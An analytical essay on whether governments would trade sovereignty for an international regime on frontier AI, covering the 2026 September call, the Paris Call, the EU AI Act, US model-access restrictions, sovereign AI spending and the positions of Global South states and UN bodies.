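Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed the call for control because the risks of AI cross borders, so effective safeguards require cooperation (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). In the launch statement, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said that countries could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, wanted the most advanced models to develop only as fast as people could keep control of them.

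The call never mentions sovereignty. The "control" in its title means human control over machines, not a state's control over what happens to its people. A company in San Francisco could control its models perfectly and still leave Norway with no say in how the company used them.

The later Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November, comes closer to the new-sovereignty argument. It states the argument's premise, that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026)). But neither declaration concludes that a regime would make its members more sovereign, nor did Wong, Stubb and Støre when they explained the September call. They may have had no need to, since most of their countries would give up very little.

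### What a signature proves

The September call is non-binding and asks UN members only to explore an institution. It sets no threshold, deadline or budget. Reporter.gr, citing the Wall Street Journal, observes that the countries pushing hardest for global safeguards mostly use AI and do not host the leading developers. Their fear can still be sincere, just as a small country can truly want large producers to stop making ozone-destroying chemicals. But a government's call for limits on other countries is weak evidence that it would accept those limits itself.

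The Netherlands is a partial exception because it is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. A Dutch promise to sell only to countries that followed common rules would be costly and would matter a great deal, but the Dutch government did not have to make such a promise to sign.

Governments have signed joint statements on AI risk before. In May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed in Seoul that frontier AI could pose "severe risks", for example by helping terrorists to obtain chemical or biological weapons. The signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* include India, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United States. Two years later, after a presidential election, the US government was rejecting global governance of AI altogether.

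France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call at its launch, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The companies' participation makes it more useful than the September call in one respect, because some of the companies that other countries worry about have made promises themselves. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a shared repository. But the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lets "competent national authorities" set or recognise the safety standards, so each government keeps its own rules.

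The French and Canadian versions of the declaration differ by one item. Both list what governments and companies urgently need to improve, including transparency and incident reporting, but only the French version includes verification. One version may just be an earlier draft. Still, verification is the item most likely to limit sovereignty, because it requires governments or companies to let outsiders inspect what they are doing.

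Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did the United States, although Bessent took part in the meeting. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on assessing risk but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Rich countries without a leading developer commonly take this position because they want to share information and remain free to set their own laws.

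### Europe's two binding instruments

Treaties and delegated powers are better evidence of what governments think than declarations are. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires its parties to make sure AI is used in ways compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members.

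The treaty contains few requirements that would restrain a frontier developer. It exempts national security, lets each member choose how to apply its principles to private companies, and provides for reports and meetings instead of inspections. A government could ratify it and still have no influence over how OpenAI tests its agents. Countries outside Europe can join, and several of them, including Japan, Mexico and the United States, helped negotiate it, though India and the African states did not.

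The EU's AI Act goes much further. National authorities enforce most of it, but the member states gave the European Commission exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

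If Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, threatened to shut a model out of its market, an American developer might well accept the loss. Few developers would want to lose the EU's market of about 450 million people. Estonia gave up the right to supervise these models itself, which it could hardly have used, and gained a share in a regulator that companies have to take seriously. This is the best example of the new-sovereignty argument in AI so far, although the Commission had only had the power to fine for three months in November 2026, and there is little evidence yet about whether that power makes models safer.

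States with more to lose were less willing to accept binding rules. In November 2023, while governments were still negotiating the act, France, Germany and Italy opposed such rules for the underlying models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany had their own developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. All three states eventually accepted a compromise, but they had behaved much like state A in the earlier example, even though their companies were far behind the American ones.

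Some critics think Europe should use its existing powers before asking for a global institution. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, argues that governments are losing control of the companies that make AI, not of the technology. A global agreement would take years, he says, whereas the EU and the United States could already enforce European law and the laws against hacking. He thinks prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end the companies' irresponsible behaviour (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

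Spielkamp is right that the first of the four questions needs a careful answer, because the EU has more control over foreign developers than its leaders sometimes suggest. But the AI Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market, and OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A European prosecutor who wanted to charge an American executive would need American help. The EU can also lose its influence over a developer if another government stops it from selling in Europe.

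### The American restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States restricted access to Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign governments, companies and individuals (MLex's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). At the G7 summit in France that month, European leaders asked the United States to share access to the latest models. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that sharing access was in their "mutual interest" because their financial systems are connected and each side uses the other's technology (The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026)).

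Under the restrictions, the EU could still pass any law it liked about Mythos 5, but another government had decided whether Europeans could use it. Europe's status as an ally did not prevent this. Even a short restriction can affect how a bank or a hospital plans, because another could come at any time.

A reasonable argument for restrictions of this kind is that a model good at finding security flaws can do a lot of damage in the wrong hands. An international regime might also limit who could use such a model, but foreign governments could have helped write the rules and would have had somewhere to complain. The nuclear treaty's record on sharing technology suggests they should not expect too much from this.

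### Sovereign AI as the alternative

Many governments would prefer to own the technology. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, told the Brussels Economic Forum in May that sovereignty means being free to make one's own choices, and that in the age of AI this requires control over data, infrastructure and models (Chronicle.lu (2026)). The new-sovereignty argument rests on nearly the same idea, that legal freedom is worth little without effective control. But Frieden wanted to gain that control through AI built "by Europe".

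After the American restrictions, his position had obvious appeal. The European AI Forum, which represents national AI associations, called for an "AI Sovereignty Summit" and asked governments to triple public investment in European models. France, Germany and the Commission had already planned a joint non-profit project to develop frontier AI. CFG, a Brussels think tank, expected it to be the world's best-funded project of its kind and thought it should focus on more reliable models. A project like this combines both approaches, since no member would own it alone.

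Governments have committed large sums to sovereign AI. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. India's national AI programme has a budget of roughly $1.2 billion, and Brazil's plan for 2024 to 2028 comes to 23 billion reais (about $4 billion). Public bodies that test models for safety cost far less. Chips are much more expensive than inspectors, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it suggests that governments find it easier to justify spending on AI they will own.

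Sovereign AI has several weaknesses. Most countries that build a data centre fill it with American-designed chips, so they exchange dependence on a foreign model for dependence on foreign hardware. Data centres are also targets, as the strikes in the Gulf showed. Demand may also be too low. Frieden (2026) warned that Europe's gigafactories could become "ghost factories with no customers" if companies and governments did not use AI more.

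Owning a model gives a state access to AI, but the larger problem is that it does not protect the state from other people's AI. An Australian model would not have kept AI agents out of the Medicare portal. The June restrictions gave states a reason to build their own models, and the attack on Hugging Face a month later gave them a reason to seek common rules. A government could sensibly respond to both. But if many states built frontier models, a regime would have more developers to inspect, and more of its members would have something to lose from a cap.

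Some governments are trying to secure their supplies through an alliance instead. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to protect the technologies and infrastructure behind advanced AI and to reduce excessive dependence on any one supplier. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were expected to follow. "No nation can secure the foundations of the SI [superintelligence] era alone," the State Department said (Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026)). The United States therefore accepts the premise of the new-sovereignty argument for chips and energy, though not for safety. Its partners get working groups on supply chains, security and the adoption of AI, but membership in these groups would not have given them access to Mythos 5 in June.

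### States outside the Western economic core

Commentators often write as if "the Global South" had a single position on AI. The lists of signatories suggest otherwise:

| | September call | Paris Call | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kenya, South Africa** | Yes | No | No |
| **India, Qatar** | No | No | Yes |
| **Brazil, Saudi Arabia** | No | No | No |
| **United Arab Emirates** | Yes | No | Yes |
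| **Bahrain** | Yes | Yes | No |

These are the signatories at each launch. Kenya, South Africa and Brazil also helped found China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

India was absent from the September call, but it has acknowledged the dangers of frontier AI, most clearly in Seoul in 2024. At an AI summit he co-chaired in Paris in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for collective work on standards and risks, but he also said that governance had to include access for poorer countries, which were short of computing power, skilled people, data and money. India's AI programme subsidises chips for researchers and start-ups and pays for models in Indian languages. At home, the government has preferred to rely on existing laws and voluntary measures.

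India may also object to an institution that acts when models cross a threshold, because it could restrain countries that reach the threshold late more than those already past it. India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also restrains latecomers more. This is speculation about India's motives, but anyone designing an AI regime would be wise to expect the objection.

In July 2025 the BRICS countries, which include India, South Africa, China and the UAE, issued a statement on governing AI at a meeting chaired by Brazil. They wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, affirmed each country's right to make its own rules, and asked for fairer access to the technology. They discussed sovereignty openly, and meant both legal freedom and the capacity to develop AI. They did not suggest giving up any legal freedom to gain that capacity.

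African governments have mostly asked for capacity. They proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. South Africa used its G20 presidency that year to promote an initiative on computing power, training and data for Africa. The September call reflects these concerns with requests that all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, and that stronger oversight not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits.

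Kenya would need expertise to make use of a regime at all, so expertise is more than a side payment to it. If an institution told its members that a new model was safe, Kenya would have to take the institution's word unless it had people who could check. Singapore has its own AI Safety Institute, which develops tools for evaluating models (CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*), so it would get more control than Kenya from the same membership.

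Kenya and South Africa have joined both the September call and the Chinese organisation. Joining both makes sense for countries that cannot yet tell which will matter. But they have less to bargain with than Indonesia had when it withheld virus samples, because frontier developers don't depend on anything that Kenya alone can provide.

The Gulf states are in a stronger position because they have money, cheap energy and an interest in hosting very large data centres, but they still need American chips. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, G42 agreed under American pressure to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The UAE accepted this limit on its choice of suppliers without an international institution, a vote or a right of appeal. A regime with published conditions might look attractive by comparison, though the UAE could also fear that the conditions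 would be stricter than those it can negotiate itself.

### What the UN offers

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies in which these countries have equal formal standing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence without recommending particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and researchers. Neither covers military uses of AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, and the United States voted against.

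The panel could be valuable to a government with no evaluators of its own. On the day of the September call, it warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and Guterres asked frontier laboratories and national safety institutes to contribute to its work (The Straits Times). The panel has no power to demand access to a model, so its knowledge of the most dangerous systems will depend partly on what their developers choose to share.

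The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026 (Chronicle.lu, *Luxembourg highlights trust based AI governance at UN dialogue*, 2026). Frieden told the meeting that the aim should be "to build an AI that people trust" (Frieden, in *AI of Humanity, by Humanity, and for Humanity*, 2026), and few governments would disagree. Every country can speak at the Dialogue, but the Dialogue cannot set binding rules, so its members give up no legal freedom and gain no direct control over anyone's AI.

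Britain may offer another route to an agreement. Stanciuc reports that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not sign the September call but wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa, but it works by consensus, and many poorer countries have no seat of their own.

### The four questions

Most of these governments have little control over frontier developers, and the June restrictions showed that many could not count on access to their models. The EU is a partial exception because companies want to sell to its 450 million people.

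So far, only the EU's shared enforcement has given states new powers over developers, and those states gave the Commission real authority in return. The September call, the Paris Call and the UN bodies involve giving up much less authority. They may spread useful information, but a member that objected to an American or Chinese training run still could not stop it.

Smaller rich countries wrote the first drafts of what a regime might do, and two African governments signed one of them. The text included access to expertise but not access to chips and frontier models, which matters at least as much to India, Brazil and the Gulf states. A regime that offered only safety would probably attract fewer of these governments.

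Governments clearly accept that they cannot manage the risks alone. They may not be willing to give up significant sovereignty, which is much less clear because almost nobody outside the EU has asked them to. The Netherlands could show its willingness by making exports of chip-making machines depend on common safety rules, and the UAE could show its own by opening its data centres to foreign inspectors.
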